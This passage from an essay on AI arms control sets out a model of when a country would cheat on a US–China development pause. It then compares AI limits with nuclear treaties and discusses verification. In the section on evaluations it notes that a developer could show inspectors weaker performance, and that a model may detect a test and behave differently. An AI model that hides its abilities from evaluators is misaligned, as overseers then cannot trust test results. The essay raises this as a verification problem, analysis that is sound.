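Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has in mind agreements such as Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips, and all training takes place in audited data centres.

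His main example has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models for 36 months but keep installing chips, so their compute doubles every six months. He assumes that four times as much compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to overtake the leader's paused models. That is twice its original lag, because most of its progress came from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7, because by then it has many more chips.

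Gan then asks whether a country would gain by cheating. He gives each country a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances alone gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6. He assumes that survival is worth 1 and that control of the technology is worth 4, split equally unless one country wins it. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's value, and development subtracts 0.8. A country in a mutual pause therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

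When inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes development, and the cheat gets the value of a race, 1.0, instead of 3.2. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay as long as:

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5

This requires *p* to be at least 32 percent. If inspectors would average *m* discoveries a month and have *w* months, their chance of making at least one is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32 percent, *m* must be at least 0.383 / *w*, so monitoring must be more intensive when there is less time.

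Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m* in the same units. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a pause compared with a race, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only while *w* is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each side's payoff by more than the agreement raises it, and support for the agreement lapses.

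| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No support from the start |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's compute and learns nothing from it | No support from the start |
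| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan stresses that he chose the values for illustration and that the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the result matters more than the month, and it holds in his model whenever compute keeps growing while the agreement's value and cost stay fixed. Plan A's pause would need cheaper monitoring or some other change to last five years.

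His test is also modest. A 32 percent chance of being caught makes cheating unattractive to a government that calculates as he assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. A government that cared mainly about its own security would want much more monitoring.

His definition of success also matters, because he counts the follower as winning once it overtakes the leader's paused models. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses the longer race, because the leader resumes after 36 months and reaches the most advanced level first. If only that final level counts, the follower gains little by cheating.

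Gan's proposed pause would fix AI capability but let the number of chips grow, the reverse of the 1972 Interim Agreement, which capped launchers while warheads multiplied. The extra chips would let a country expand its AI capability quickly if the pause ended, much as the unused warhead space on American missiles under New START would let the United States add warheads quickly if that treaty ended.

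If the two countries also froze their chips, the catch-up time in the model would stop shrinking. But Gan assumes that neither country does capability research during the pause. If small experiments continued to improve algorithms threefold a year, and this worked like extra compute, the effect would be almost as strong as the fourfold annual growth in chips in his model. Support for the agreement would then lapse after about two years. A longer-lasting agreement would have to restrain both hardware and research, as MIRI's draft does, or make monitoring much cheaper.

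### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Kissinger, who had opposed a halt to MIRV tests in 1969, described three differences between nuclear weapons and AI in a 2023 article on arms control with the political scientist Graham Allison. Private companies lead AI development, while governments led nuclear weapons development. AI is digital and needs less physical infrastructure. It also changes so quickly that negotiators may agree on limits for systems that are already out of date. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) discuss these differences and add that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements.

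The role of private companies is the least serious of these differences. Baker notes that the IAEA already inspects commercial nuclear plants, and that governments accepted this despite fears for trade secrets. AI companies would want similar protection for their models and data, which is why much research on verification is about how to check a computation without revealing it.

It matters more that software can be copied. The weights of Llama 3 405B, the numbers that training produced, take up about 800 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary storage drive. Inspectors can watch a crew remove a warhead from a missile, but they could never be sure that no copies of a model remained. In its draft, MIRI accepts that governments cannot stop people from using models already released, so it aims to prevent further training instead. Limiting chips still helps somewhat, because a stolen model needs hardware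 to run on.

Rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency would weaken any fixed limit on computing power. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and the missiles it covered changed little in that time. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given level of AI performance would fall by a factor of about 15 during a negotiation of the same length.

Silos also had no civilian use, so freezing their number did not harm the rest of the economy. The chips that train a dangerous model can also help design medicines or run office software. Governments would therefore be reluctant to cap them tightly, and a loose cap would leave more room for growth in efficiency. Uranium is a better comparison in this respect, since power stations need it too. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting the data centres used for large-scale AI development would cost at most about as much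 as the inspections that states already accept for nuclear energy.

AI capability has no unit like the warhead, and this may be the hardest difference to overcome. American and Soviet negotiators spent years arguing about which weapons to count, but both knew that one warhead could destroy one target. If two governments limited themselves to equal numbers of chips, the one with better algorithms would still be ahead. They have no agreed way to measure that lead, so they could not trade an advantage in software for one in hardware the way Washington and Moscow traded warheads for launchers in 1972.

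Some differences make verification easier. Baker points out that the supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated than that of uranium. A country without access to the leading factories would have difficulty building a large secret stock of chips.

Nuclear verification also improved as engineers invented new instruments. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside and carried one. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without opening the missile. No one could have promised such a method in 1969. AI researchers don't yet have a comparable method for detecting a model's dangerous abilities, but they have barely begun to look for one that a treaty could use.

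### Could an evaluation replace the flight test?

A ban on MIRV tests looked possible in 1969 because American radars could follow the flights. An AI agreement would need a similar moment, when outsiders can recognise a dangerous capability before it spreads. In principle, the end of a large training run is such a moment, because the model still exists only on the developer's own computers. Inspectors who tested it then could find a dangerous capability before the developer released the model or anyone else copied it.

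But outsiders have no equivalent of the radar track for detecting an evaluation, because testers type questions or set tasks inside a building. Inspectors would need access to the developer and proof that the model they tested was the one in use. Baker and colleagues designed their hardware checks partly to supply this proof, so capability tests would depend on chip verification and could not replace it.

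Flight tests were also informative because the Soviet Union needed them to succeed. Engineers who made a missile fail on purpose would have hidden its abilities from the Americans but would not have learned whether it worked. An AI developer can test a model's abilities in private and show inspectors a weaker performance. Even an honest developer may present a misleading result if the model detects the test and behaves differently.

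Inspectors could make their tests resemble ordinary work, give the model better tools, or train it briefly on a dangerous task to see whether an ability appears. These steps make hiding an ability harder but cannot prove that the model has no hidden abilities. Researchers are also trying to infer a model's abilities from its internal calculations. Fujimoto and Benz judge these methods too immature to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

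The training run may be the closer counterpart of a flight test. It comes before the capability, occupies thousands of chips for weeks and is hard to skip. However, a missile test was as visible in 1979 as in 1969, whereas the training run needed for a given capability gets smaller, and so harder to detect, every year.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have announced no limits on it. After Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements. The White House used "super intelligence",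 Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council referred to AI.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month to advance the dialogue, with another meeting due in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Nixon had protected the American lead in MIRVs for much the same reason.

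Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for AI arms control and favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods are examples. Baker also recommends starting with a small, incomplete system that governments can extend when they are ready. The IAEA's first inspections covered only research reactors, and the agency began searching for undeclared sites about thirty years later.
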